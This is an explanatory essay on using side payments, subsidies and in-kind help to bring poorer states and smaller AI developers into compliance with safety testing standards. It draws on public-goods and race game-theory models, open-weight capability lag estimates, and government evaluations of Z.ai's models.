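# Side payments and subsidies for AI safety compliance by poorer states and smaller labs

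## Who would be paid, for what, and why

A side payment is a transfer, in money or in kind, that one party makes so that another accepts an agreement it would otherwise refuse. In the case of AI, richer states and companies would pay poorer states and smaller developers to comply with safety standards. These less-resourced actors have far less money, computing power or expertise than the leaders. The payment could be cash, computing power, technology or services. The standard might require a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, or to withhold it if the tests go badly.

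The case for payments starts with the fact that safety measures benefit people who don't pay for them. A lab that spends a month testing a model pays the testers and loses a month of sales. If the tests stop the model from helping someone break into hospital networks, the hospitals gain, and most of them are not the lab's customers. Economists call a benefit like this a public good, meaning that the provider cannot exclude anyone from it and one person's use of it leaves no less for others. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that markets may supply too little AI safety because companies pay for safety measures themselves and cannot capture all of the benefit. Each company therefore has some reason to free-ride, that is, to enjoy the safety that others pay for.

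Some actors have less reason to free ride than others. Blomquist and colleagues borrow the economist Mancur Olson's notion of a "privileged group", whose members have enough resources and enough at stake to supply a public good whatever others do. A great power might test its own models for those reasons alone. Payment is worth considering for actors whose own share of the benefit is too small to justify the cost.

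### The compliance gap

A developer's safety tax is the extra cost, lost speed or lost performance that comes from making its system safe. An actor's compliance gap is its total cost of complying minus the benefit that the actor itself gets from complying.

Suppose compliance costs a small lab 10 units and is worth 4 to it. Without a subsidy, the lab would lose 6 by complying, so it does not comply. A funder that pays the lab only if it complies must therefore offer at least 6 for the lab to break even.

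The payment changes the lab's incentive only if it depends on compliance. If the lab receives T either way, it compares 4 − 10 + T from complying with T from not complying, so T cancels out and complying still loses it 6. Even an unconditional gift of 100 would not change a purely self-interested lab's decision, unless the lab had lacked the cash to comply. The figure of 6 also assumes that the funder can see whether the lab complied. If cheating may go unnoticed, the required payment is higher.

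Whether anyone should pay a lab to comply depends on what its compliance is worth to the rest of the world. If compliance costs the lab 10 and brings it only 4 in benefits, the lab loses 6 by complying. If its compliance is worth 15 to others, any payment between 6 and 15 leaves both sides better off. If it is worth only 5 to others, total benefits are 9 against a cost of 10, and it makes more sense to leave the lab alone or find a cheaper standard.

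Deciding how much to pay is difficult in practice. The 10 is the incremental cost, meaning the cost beyond what the lab would have done anyway, and a funder can at least try to audit it. The 4 depends mostly on the lab's own estimate of its interests, which the lab has good reason to understate. A funder who gives up on estimating the 4 and reimburses the full 10 overpays by 4.

### Three reasons for not complying

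Lack of money is the simplest reason, and it can prevent a lab from complying even when the lab values compliance at more than it costs. A lab might value compliance at 12, face a cost of 10, and not have 10 in the bank. Either a transfer or a loan would remove this obstacle completely.

Low revenue does not always mean that a lab is short of money. Z.ai, a Beijing developer formerly called Zhipu AI, had revenue of only $105 million in 2025 but a market value of $65 billion in July 2026, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A company in that position can probably raise the money for some safety tests, so if it skips them, the reason is likely something other than a lack of money.

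A lack of expertise raises the cost of compliance. The lab in the example might face a cost of 10 because it would have to build a testing team from nothing, while a lab that already had a team would pay 3. Cash helps only if there is someone to hire. If lending the lab a team and ready-made tests cuts its cost from 10 to 5, the gap falls from 6 to 1. A transfer can therefore supply expertise, though more slowly than money, and it is often better to provide that expertise in kind.

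Unwillingness to lose ground to rivals is the hardest obstacle to overcome with payments. Suppose 7 of the lab's compliance cost of 10 comes from losing customers and standing while it tests and its competitors release products. A funder could in principle compensate the lab for that loss. But the loss shrinks if competitors accept the same delay, so an agreement that binds them may achieve more than a larger payment. Between states, the lost ground may be military, and a government may refuse to name any price for it.

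Paying in computing power would restore some of the lost ground, but the recipient could also use it to train a stronger model. Another option is to reduce what a state loses by not coming first. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, list this among the motives for sharing the gains from AI, because a state that expects a share whoever comes first has less reason to cut corners to get there. That seems right, but the promise of a share would have to be credible years in advance, and it would do little for a state worried about security.

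### Forms of transfer

A subsidy is a payment or discount that lowers the cost of an activity, whether or not the recipient promises anything in return. Discounted computing time for any university studying AI safety is a subsidy. The same discount is a side payment if a government offers it to another country in exchange for joining an agreement that the country would otherwise have stayed out of, although the two can look identical in a budget.

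Capacity building helps states and labs acquire skills and institutions, for instance by training evaluators or setting up a testing laboratory. It suits those that would comply if they knew how.

Benefit sharing means giving other countries access to AI systems, computing power, money or knowledge, with or without conditions. Clare and colleagues sort the proposals by what a donor would share: the resources for developing AI, such as computing power and training; access to finished systems, perhaps at lower prices in poorer countries; or the financial proceeds. They suggest that benefit sharing could support safety if access depended on adopting common governance frameworks. They also point out that AI may spread widely through ordinary commerce, as free downloads and falling prices already suggest. That would weaken the bargaining position of anyone offering access in exchange for compliance,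 because countries would have less reason to accept conditions if they could get similar systems elsewhere for free.

Three properties of a transfer, whatever its form, decide how much compliance it buys.

- **Conditionality** is a rule that links payment to something the recipient must do or achieve. A funder might release the 6 only after an outside tester has run the agreed tests.
- **Additionality** is the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the payment. If a second lab values compliance at 12 and has the 10 to spend, it would comply unpaid, and a payment of 6 to that lab adds nothing.
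- **Fungibility** is the recipient's ability to use a transfer, or the resources it frees, for something other than its stated purpose. A lab that had budgeted 3 for test hardware receives that hardware as a gift and spends its own 3 on training a bigger model.

Fungibility is especially awkward in AI because the same chips and engineers serve both safety and capability. Blomquist and colleagues add that some safety measures themselves advance capabilities, or need advanced capabilities to work. A funder who insists that all computing power go to safety work may struggle to tell it from capabilities work, even when the recipient is honest.

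### How close the followers are

The question of paying for compliance is urgent because less-resourced developers appear to be months rather than years behind the leading ones. The best available evidence for this concerns open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag between a publicly available proprietary model first reaching a given score and an open-weight model matching it. On 3 December 2026, the lag was 93 days for the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 177 days for the best American one, Amazon's Ergo. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, the research organisation Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up when the older proprietary model was not significantly better.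 Requiring the open-weight model to score strictly higher lengthens the lag to six months.

A safety standard would matter a great deal for hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in this area, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a later figure, from October, of 6 to 7 months for Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The two used different tests on different models, so the figures do not establish that the gap has stopped closing.

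The shorter estimates may understate how far the followers lag. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune harder for the public ones, and that the leading labs do not always release their best systems. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 on public ones. The lag may also be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports estimates of up to nine months for Chinese models, after the United States tightened its rules on renting out advanced chips and American labs made it harder to train on their models' outputs.

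If a standard binds only the leaders, someone outside it will have a similar dangerous ability less than a year later, even at the long end of the estimates. Followers can catch up without the leaders' budgets. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in January 2026, scores 148, while OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Kimi K2.5 used roughly a tenth of the estimated training computation, though this ratio is uncertain because Epoch AI labels its estimate for GPT-5 speculative.

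These figures measure openness, so they don't show which developers are short of money. Amazon and Alibaba also publish model weights, for example, and Amazon does not need a subsidy.

### States that build and states that host

Few states could withhold an advanced model, because few have developers that make one. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish the nations that develop frontier AI from those that mainly implement AI made elsewhere, and note that this disparity leaves safety cooperation to a handful of decision-makers. They also worry that talk of collective responsibility could let the leading developers avoid their own. A scheme that pays small actors while the largest ones comply loosely would deserve that criticism.

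A state that mainly hosts or uses AI can instead control who rents the chips in its data centres, secure the models that run there, and check systems before its hospitals or ministries adopt them. These measures can be expensive. According to reports summarised by Tom's Hardware, data centres in Asia had been renting capacity to Chinese companies, and the region had computing capacity to spare after American export controls tightened. Those controls have nothing to do with model testing, but a safety standard that required host countries to turn customers away would cost them income in a similar way.

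### What compliance would require in two cases

For a small lab, the nearest real example is again Z.ai. In August 2026 the company said it would delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the weights after an evaluation with vetted security partners. The company had published no safety framework for the preceding model, GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

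Computing for tests like these can be inexpensive. AISI estimates that one long run of GLM-5.2 through a simulated attack on a corporate network costs about $46, so ten runs cost about $460. Hiring experts to build the simulated network and interpret the results costs more. A developer would probably lose more still from delay. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind the proprietary frontier when its weights came out, and a two-week wait would have widened that gap by about a fifth.

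Withholding the weights for two weeks may not be enough, either. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. A stricter standard might require the lab to keep the weights private permanently because, as AISI stresses, a developer cannot withdraw them after release and users can remove the safeguards. A company whose appeal rests on open weights would lose far more from this than from a two-week delay, so a funder would have to pay it more.

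An agreement might oblige each member state to test a new model before its public agencies use it, even if the state has no testing institute. CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 shows what this testing could involve. Its staff downloaded the weights, ran the model on their own cloud servers with high-end chips, and reproduced some of the developer's published scores to rule out errors in the set-up. They then ran benchmarks, including several that CAISI keeps private. For comparison, they used versions of leading American models that have some safeguards switched off and are not available to the public.

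A developer's own claims may be an unreliable substitute for independent testing. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but on a private software test CAISI measured it as significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. Z.ai had reported no results on hacking ability or safeguards, which would matter most for a safety standard.

A grant would pay for the servers, but it would not quickly produce the evaluators. An institute that owns private tests also has good reason not to share them, because a test loses its value once developers can train on it. The cheapest transfer would be for an existing institute to share its findings, but the recipient could not check them itself and would depend on a foreign government to judge foreign products. Clare and colleagues list such dependence among the difficulties that benefit sharing poses for states that want more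 control over their own technology.

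## Economic models of paying others to join an agreement

How much it is worth paying a poorer actor to comply depends on how everyone's efforts combine. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian distinguishes cases where the outcome depends on the sum of all efforts (total effort), the smallest effort (weakest link), or the largest effort (best shot).

Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is the usual example of a total-effort good, since a tonne avoided counts the same in any country. *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods* (Lei, Tucker and Vesely, 2007) gives medical examples of the other two types. Eradicating a contagious disease is a weakest-link good, because the disease can spread again from any country that fails to control it. Finding a cure for cancer is a best-shot good, because one successful laboratory is enough.

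### One rich actor and one poor actor

Suppose a rich actor values a unit of safety at 10 and a poor actor values it at 2. Compliance costs each of them 4, so the poor actor will not comply unless someone pays it at least 2. Assume for now that the rich actor can see whether the poor actor complied.

In the weakest-link case, the two actors get a unit of safety only if both comply. Without a payment, the poor actor would lose 2 even if both complied, so it refuses. The rich actor then doesn't comply either, because it would spend 4 and get nothing. If both comply, the rich actor gains 10 − 4 = 6 before any transfer, so any transfer between 2 and 6 makes both better off.

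With total effort, each actor that complies adds a unit. The rich actor complies in any case because its benefit of 10 exceeds its cost of 4. The poor actor's compliance adds another 10 to the rich actor's benefit, so the payment can range from 2 to 10. The maximum is higher than before because the rich actor would bear its own cost of 4 with or without a deal.

With a best shot, the rich actor complies and has no reason to pay the poor actor to comply too, because a second effort adds nothing. It would also gain nothing by paying the poor actor to do the work instead. The poor actor already gets the result for free, so it would want its full cost of 4, which is as much as the rich actor would save. Such a deal makes sense only if the poor actor can do the work more cheaply.

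A transfer does not settle the weakest-link case by itself. Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* reproduces a textbook game in which two players each get a benefit of 2 if both pay a cost of 1, and no benefit otherwise. Whether both contribute or neither does, neither player gains by changing its choice alone. A poor actor promised 3 for its own compliance would still hesitate if it doubted that the rich actor would comply. The funder therefore has to make both its payment and its own compliance credible.

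### Holding out for a higher price

A weakest-link agreement is harder to fund when it includes more poor actors. Each needs a payment of at least 2 to join, and the rich actor has 6 to spend. The rich actor can keep up to 4 if there is one poor actor, 2 if there are two, and nothing if there are three. With three, the four actors' total costs and total benefits are both 16, so the agreement only breaks even. With a fourth poor actor, costs would exceed benefits.

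Bargaining can fail even when there is something to gain. In the case of two poor actors, the rich actor gets a benefit of 10 if both join, bears its own cost of 4, and pays each of them 2, which leaves it 2 better off. But if it has already paid the first actor and cannot get the money back, it would pay the second up to 6, since it still has only its own 4 to spend to get the benefit of 10. It could then spend a total of 12 for that benefit. A rich actor that foresees this may never make the first payment. Economists call it holdout when someone whose consent is necessary delays to extract a higher price.

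The rich actor can avoid that loss by making every payment conditional on everyone's compliance, but this does not stop the haggling. If the first poor actor has agreed to 2, the second can still ask for up to 4. If both ask for 4, their demands total 8 and there is no deal. Making everyone the same final offer would help if the poor actors believed it was final. They have reason to doubt that, because the rich actor would gain by offering more after a refusal.

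Holdout is much less of a problem when safety depends on total effort. If one poor actor refuses, the rich actor loses only the 10 that actor's compliance would have brought, and its deals with the others keep their value. If it pays three poor actors 2 each, the rich actor gains a net 24.

A rich actor can also limit the price if it can protect itself. Brooks uses the economist Jack Hirshleifer's standard illustration of a weakest link, a low-lying island where each resident builds part of the sea wall and the flood comes in at the lowest part. Brooks objects that a resident who distrusts the neighbours can wall off his own land on every side. In Brooks's example of a square island with two residents, that means building along three lengths instead of two.

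Suppose the rich actor in the numerical example could protect itself fully for 7. It would gain 3 without anyone's help, so it would pay the poor actors no more than 3 in total, which is enough to buy the compliance of one but not two. Cooperation can still cost less overall. In Brooks's example, actors who build separately need five lengths of wall, but they need only four if they build together, because nobody needs a wall across the middle.

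### Money or help in kind

A funder can give money or provide the safety measure directly. *Weakest-link public goods* (Vicary and Sandler, 2002) studies this choice. As Lei and colleagues describe the model, two countries first decide on cash transfers and then decide how much to contribute to the public good in either country. Cash may leave both countries better off than help in kind if they are equally efficient at producing the good.

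Lei and colleagues analyse a closely related model in which each country divides its wealth between private spending *c* and safety. Its satisfaction is *Ac*<sup>1−*a*</sup>*G*<sup>*a*</sup>, where *G* is the lower of the two countries' safety levels and *A* is a constant. Each country would therefore like to spend a share *a* of its wealth on safety. A rich country gains from giving money only if the poor country holds less than *a*/(1 + *a*) of their joint wealth, and it then gives just enough to raise the poor country's wealth to that level.

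Let *a* be one half and the countries' joint wealth 90, so that the rich country gives money if the poor one has less than 30. Their formulas then produce these results:

| Poor country's own wealth | Aid | Safety level | Poor country's private spending | Rich country's private spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | none | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| 20 | 10 in cash | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| 20 | 10 in kind | 15 | 15 | 45 |
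| 10 | none | 5 | 5 | 75 |
| 10 | 20 in cash | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| 10 | 20 in kind | 20 | 10 | 40 |

When the poor country has 20, the form of aid makes no difference. Without aid, it would spend 10 of its own money on safety. After receiving 10 in kind, it spends only 5 and puts the other 5 to private uses. Economists call this neutrality, and it follows from fungibility.

When the poor country has only 10, it plans to spend 5 on safety and can cut that only to zero. Help in kind therefore raises safety to 20, while the same amount of cash raises it to 15. The rich country prefers to help in kind, but the poor country prefers cash because its satisfaction under the formula is 15 with cash and about 14.1 with help in kind.

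The argument for in-kind help is strongest where the recipient would have done almost nothing on its own. That may be true of a state with no testing institute, but probably not of an established lab with its own security budget.

There are two further reasons to prefer in-kind help to cash for AI. First, the donor may be far better than the recipient at producing safety, as in the earlier example of a borrowed testing team that halves a lab's cost. In that case, Vicary and Sandler's condition of equal efficiency fails. Second, cash weakens the recipient's reason to build up its own resources. In Lei and colleagues' model, a poor country below the threshold ends up with the same 30 units whatever it started with, so each extra unit of its own wealth reduces its aid by one unit.

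Recipients often know better than donors what they lack, which is a reason to give cash instead of help in kind. Help in kind also loses its advantage if the recipient can divert it, so donated computing power may work much like cash.

### Why members leave an agreement that benefits them

The discussion so far has assumed that one rich actor pays for everything. If several countries share the bill, each may prefer to let the others pay. Reviewing the theory in *International Environmental Agreements*, Carraro and Siniscalco (1997) distinguish between profitable and stable agreements. An agreement is profitable if every member does at least as well as it would if nobody cooperated. It is stable if no member would do better by leaving while the rest stay, and no outsider would do better by joining.

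An agreement can be very profitable and still collapse. In a simple model with ten identical countries, each unit of effort by any country is worth 1 to every country, and a country that makes *q* units bears a cost of *q*²/2. A country acting alone makes one unit. Members of an agreement also count the benefit to each other, so each of *k* members makes *k* units.

| Members | Total effort | Net benefit to each member | Net benefit to each outsider |
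|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | – | 9.5 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 21.5 |
| 9 | 82 | 41.5 | 81.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | – |

If all ten countries cooperate, each gets 50 instead of 9.5. But a country that left would get 81.5, because it would cut its own effort to one unit while the others carried on. Leaving a group of four would also raise a member's benefit, from 14 to 15.5, but a member of a group of three would gain nothing by leaving. *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?* (Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge, 2008) also finds that a stable agreement among identical countries has at most three members in a model of this kind.

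The number three shouldn't be taken too literally. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) proves that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation without outside enforcement, but how small depends on the problem. On some problems even three countries can't sustain it, while on others 200 can.

The three members could try to pay a fourth country to join. Joining would reduce the newcomer's payoff from 15.5 to 14, so it would need 1.5 to break even. If each member paid 0.5, its own payoff would still rise from 11.5 to 13.5. But each could then get 15.5 by leaving, so the enlarged agreement would collapse immediately. Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, conclude that transfers financed by the members themselves can enlarge an agreement, possibly to include every country, but only with some form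 of commitment. In their later review, they accept that an agreement is only partly self-enforcing if its payers have bound themselves in advance.

Finus (2004), in *Modesty pays*, argues that it assumes away the difficulty to suppose that some countries will cooperate whatever their temptation to leave, since it then follows almost trivially that they can pay others to join. He also points to the large backlog of payments under treaties that provide for transfers, such as those on ozone and biodiversity. The objection seems right as a criticism of the theory, but governments can partly commit themselves. A legislature could put several years' money into a fund in advance, which would secure the payments but wouldn't stop the donor from dropping the safety standard itself.

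Transfers may also discourage countries that would otherwise have joined without payment, because a government that expects an offer next year has a reason not to sign this year. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge describe a 1997 model by Hoel and Schneider in which staying outside carries a social cost that depends on how many others have signed. In that model, the prospect of a payment can make the largest stable agreement smaller than it would be without transfers. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge think this result depends heavily on how the model specifies the social cost.

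Carraro and Siniscalco discuss linking the agreement to something that members can withhold from outsiders, such as cooperation on technology, so that a country that leaves also loses the technology. This works best when little of the benefit leaks to outsiders, which is hard to achieve for AI while capable models are free to download. Also, if sharing a technology gives members a competitive advantage that shrinks as more countries join, they may turn away countries that want to comply.

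### What inequality between countries changes

If countries are identical, any country that pays others to join an agreement could just as well stay out itself. Scott Barrett's "International cooperation for sale" (2001) shows that strong inequality between countries can change this. In his model, as Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge summarise it, there are two types of country, and each country either pollutes or abates. If the two types differ enough, some countries would never join without payments. That effectively commits them to staying out, and payments can then bring them in without any prior promise from the payers. This produces far more cooperation than an agreement without payments could achieve.

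Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge model countries that choose how much to emit, and find that the effect of payments depends on how the countries differ. If they differ only in the cost of cutting emissions, high-cost countries can pay only a few low-cost countries to cooperate. As membership grows, the low-cost countries have more to gain by leaving, and the money available to keep them does not grow as fast. If countries differ instead in how much the damage hurts them, the number whose cooperation can be bought rises with the size of that difference.

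The ten-country example works the same way if one rich country values each unit of effort at more than 1 and pays the others to stay. The agreement holds if the members' combined benefit is at least the sum of what each could get by leaving. The largest such agreement has six members if the rich country values a unit at 10, and all ten if it values a unit at 20. The rich country gains so much from the others' efforts that it can pay them enough to stay and still prefer to remain a member itself.

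More recent theory also favours unequal groups. Finus and McGinty (2015), in *The Anti-paradox of Cooperation*, allow benefits and costs to differ in any way and conclude that diversity is an advantage. For weakest-link goods, such as measures against money laundering, Caparrós and Finus (2016), in *Public Good Agreements under the Weakest-link Technology*, find that identical countries need no agreement to coordinate their policies. In the journal version, they report that cooperation among unequal countries fails without transfers, but that inequality may be an asset when transfers are made.

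These results hold only under certain conditions. In Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge's model, only one or two countries with large damages can pay others to join, and all signatories comply fully. They also note that transfers can help in other researchers' simulations, but that the outcome depends crucially on the transfer rule, the model and the data.

For AI, the theory suggests that payments are more promising when a large economy fears a harm that matters little to a small state than when it only wants others to do the cheap part of the work. The United States, China, or both might pay, though each would prefer that the other did.

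### Which case fits which AI risk

The same risk can look like a weakest-link problem or a total-effort problem, depending on how likely one careless actor is to cause the harm. Suppose two labs could each cause a disaster independently, and compliance cuts each lab's chance of doing so to 1%. If a non-compliant lab has a 10% chance, the total risk is 19% when neither complies, about 11% when one does, and 2% when both do. Each lab's compliance removes 8 or 9 percentage points, so the efforts roughly add up, as in a total-effort problem. If a non-compliant lab has a 95% chance, the problem is close to a pure weakest link, because the first lab's compliance lowers the total risk only from nearly 100% to 95%, while the second lab's lowers it to 2%.

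The release of dangerous open-weight models seems close to a weakest-link problem. Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 would have protected few people if another developer had published an equally capable model in the meantime. Theft is similar when several companies hold copies of the same model, because a thief needs to steal only the least secure copy. If that is right, a funder has to pay every relevant developer, and each of them can hold out for a larger payment.

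The weakest-link model is probably incomplete. A developer far behind the frontier may have no model dangerous enough to matter, in which case the funder can ignore it. If the leaders withhold a capability that followers take months to reach, defenders also gain time to fix their software. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, call such intermediate cases "weaker-link" goods, in which the smallest effort matters most but additional effort by others still helps. Their examples of intermediate cases include computer viruses.

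Gaining time changes the range of payments that both sides would accept. In the earlier example, the rich actor values safety at 10 and the poor one values it at 2. If the rich actor's compliance alone secures half the benefit, the poor actor gets a benefit of 1 without complying, so it needs a payment of at least 3 to comply. The rich actor would gain only another 5 from the poor actor's compliance and would pay no more than that. The range shrinks from 2–6 to 3–5. Defences such as faster software updates would narrow it further, for the reason Brooks gives about private walls.

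The total-effort model fits harms that many separate systems cause in small amounts, such as fraud or errors in public services. Each hospital or ministry that tests a system before using it prevents some harm, whatever the others do. A funder can start with the cheapest recipients and needn't wait for universal agreement. But a small state that tests its own public services may get most of the benefit itself. Foreign governments would then have little reason of their own to pay, though they might do so as development aid.

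Safety research looks most like a best-shot public good. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to detect deception in models and publishes it, others don't need to find it themselves. Blomquist and colleagues observe that advances in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, tend to spread through the field even when their owners restrict them at first. On this view, rich countries should fund the research wherever it is most likely to succeed, and they should give the results away.

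A published safety method protects people only if developers use it. Blomquist and colleagues note that the expertise and institutions needed to apply safety practices can be scarce, and that countries may keep safety tools private to preserve a technological advantage. A leading lab might spend millions developing a method that then delays each of a small lab's AI models by a month. The leading lab has no reason to pay the small lab to repeat the research, but it may have reason to compensate it for the delay. In a race, the delay also changes the competitors' relative positions, which these economic models leave out.

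## Models of subsidies in an AI development race

In a race, help for one developer changes what its rivals do. A small lab that gets cheap chips may test its models more thoroughly, train stronger ones, or both. A leading lab may then cut its own testing to stay ahead. Five game-theoretic models examine these reactions. None uses data on actual subsidies, so they can show what would make a subsidy help or backfire, but not how often either happens.

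### Cheaper computing power for everyone

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model a race between developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety:

performance = *B* × (computing power for performance)<sup>β</sup>

safety = *A* × (computing power for safety)<sup>α</sup> ÷ performance<sup>θ</sup>

*A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is at each task, and α and β determine how fast the results grow with more computing power. The safety tax, θ, measures how much a gain in performance reduces safety. If θ is zero, performance has no effect on safety. Safety means the odds that the developer causes no disaster, so a safety level of 9 corresponds to a 90% chance of avoiding one.

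A developer's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance. A developer with a performance of 3 against a single rival's 1 wins three times out of four. The winner gets a prize worth 1 unless there is a disaster, in which case nobody gets the prize and every developer bears a cost. In the main version of the model any developer can cause a disaster, and in a second version only the winner can.

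If a funder lowers the price of computing power for two identical developers, the risk of disaster rises when θ is greater than α/β and falls when θ is smaller. For example, if α and β are both 0.5, the threshold is 1, and a developer that quadruples its work on both safety and performance doubles its performance. The extra safety work would also double its safety, but the higher performance divides safety by 2<sup>θ</sup>. If θ is 2, the odds of avoiding a disaster fall from 9:1 to 4.5:1, so the developer's risk of causing one rises from 10% to 18%. If θ is 0.5, the risk falls from 10% to about 7%. The developer in this example expands both kinds of work equally, but Jensen and colleagues find the same threshold when developers choose how much to expand each.

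It is hard to say which side of the threshold real AI development is on. Jensen and colleagues suggest that θ may be low or even negative where customers buy only safe products, as with self-driving cars. It is probably well above zero for hacking ability, because a generally stronger model tends to be better at hacking. Jensen and colleagues also acknowledge that far less research has been done on how safety grows with computing power than on how performance does.

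### Small and large subsidies to one developer

If only one developer gets cheaper computing power, a small subsidy can again raise the risk of disaster, unless θ is low. A very large subsidy lowers the risk, and the chance of avoiding a disaster approaches 100% as the recipient's price approaches zero.

The contest rule explains the reversal. If a developer's chance of winning is *w*, a 1% improvement in its performance raises that chance by about *w*(1 − *w*) percentage points. That is 0.25 points for a developer with a 50% chance, 0.09 for one with a 90% chance, and 0.01 for one with a 99% chance. A developer far in the lead therefore gains little from improving its performance further and can put its cheap computing power into safety. Its rivals also gain little from improving, because they are almost certain to lose.

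This result depends on the prize having a fixed size. A real company earns more from a better model even if no competitor is close, so it would keep spending on performance. Jensen and colleagues accept that the result is not strictly true in that case. The subsidy also has to be so large that nobody else can practically compete, so the funder chooses the winner. To choose a small lab or a poor state, the funder would first have to pay for it to overtake the current leaders, which few funders could afford.

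### The case for subsidising the leader

With a moderate budget, a funder might do more for safety by helping the developer that is already ahead. Jensen and colleagues compare two developers, one of which gets twice the performance from the same computing power. The subsidy halves the recipient's price. If the safety tax is very high, any subsidy does harm, but subsidising the more productive developer does the least harm. If the tax is somewhat lower, subsidising only the more productive developer is better than the alternatives, including no subsidy.

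Aid to the less productive developer backfires in these cases because it narrows the gap between the two. The stronger developer comes under more pressure to sacrifice safety for performance. The weaker one still has a strong reason to neglect safety, since it is behind and safety is expensive. Aid to the stronger developer widens the gap and relieves some of the pressure on it.

The ranking reverses when the safety tax is low and any developer can cause a disaster. Both developers are then willing to invest in safety, and a wider gap mainly leads the weaker one to invest less in it. If only the winner can cause a disaster, the stronger developer is the better recipient whenever θ is above −1, which probably covers most realistic cases.

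*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) offers a related argument against helping the laggard. In its model, if competitors are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. A transfer that helps it catch up could therefore remove a reason not to use the technology.

The case for paying the leader has weaknesses. A small lab may be short of money without being unproductive in Jensen and colleagues' sense. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, for example, nearly matched the older GPT-5 with apparently far less computation. Paying the leader also does little to prevent disasters caused by others. If the leader were perfectly safe and the laggard had a 20% chance of causing a disaster, the total risk would still be 20%.

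Most importantly, the recipient in the model gets the discount whether or not it does any safety work. Jensen and colleagues leave it to future research to model discounts given in return for safety commitments. Requiring the laggard to use the extra chips for safety might make the aid much less harmful, because the laggard would gain less ground. But this benefit is limited, since the lab could move its own chips from safety work to training.

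Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising the developer that cares more about safety reliably helps only if its rival is far more careless, believing that safety is very easy to achieve, and only if the winner alone can cause a disaster. If developers differ instead in how bad they think a disaster would be, subsidising the less worried one is often better. A lead takes some pressure off the less worried developer, while the more worried one won't sacrifice as much safety to keep up as its rival would.

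Jensen and colleagues tested these claims by solving the game on a computer for many combinations of parameters, and accepted a claim if it held in every combination they tried. They did not prove any of the claims mathematically, so the results may fail for values they did not test.

### Rewards from rivals

Another approach is to help only developers that act safely. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) studies rewards that competitors give each other in a race between two developers. A safe developer pays a small cost in each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer pays nothing and moves at a higher speed *s*. The first to finish gets a prize, which the developers share if they tie. A winner that ignored safety throughout may lose everything in a disaster. The developers also share a small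 market income in each round, which hardly matters when the prize is large.

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if the disaster risk is above 1 − 1/*s*. But developers in the model copy whoever is more successful, and safe behaviour spreads only if the risk is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). If unsafe developers move at a speed of 1.5, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78, which gives three regions:

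- Below 0.33, unsafe development spreads, and it is also better for the developers as a group.
- Between 0.33 and 0.78, the developers would do better if all of them were safe, but unsafe development spreads.
- Above 0.78, safe development is better for the group and spreads without any intervention.

In this model, incentives for safety are useful only in the middle region, which is a dilemma. However, "better for the group" counts only the developers' own payoffs. When a disaster happens in this game, the reckless winner loses its prize and no one else is harmed. If outsiders also suffered, safety could be worth promoting at risks well below 0.33.

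Han and colleagues then add a third type of developer, which always acts safely and also rewards safe rivals by speeding them up, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. Giving the reward slows the giver down. Suppose the giver loses 1.5 units of speed and the recipient gains 3. With a disaster risk of 0.6, in the middle of the range where the dilemma arises, their formulas give the following payoffs. The unit is the prize divided by the number of rounds a safe developer needs to finish, and the table leaves out the small market income and safety costs.

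| Payoff to | Against a safe developer | Against an unsafe developer | Against a rewarder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 0.5 | 0 | 4 |
| Unsafe developer | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Rewarder | 0 | 0 | 1.25 |

In a population split evenly between safe and unsafe developers, the unsafe ones earn more on average (0.45 against 0.25), so others copy them. In an even split between rewarders and unsafe developers, the rewarders earn more (about 0.63 against 0.45), because two rewarders who meet speed each other up. Rewarders have this advantage whenever the disaster risk is above

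1 − (1 + 3 − 1.5) / (3 × 1.5) ≈ 0.44.

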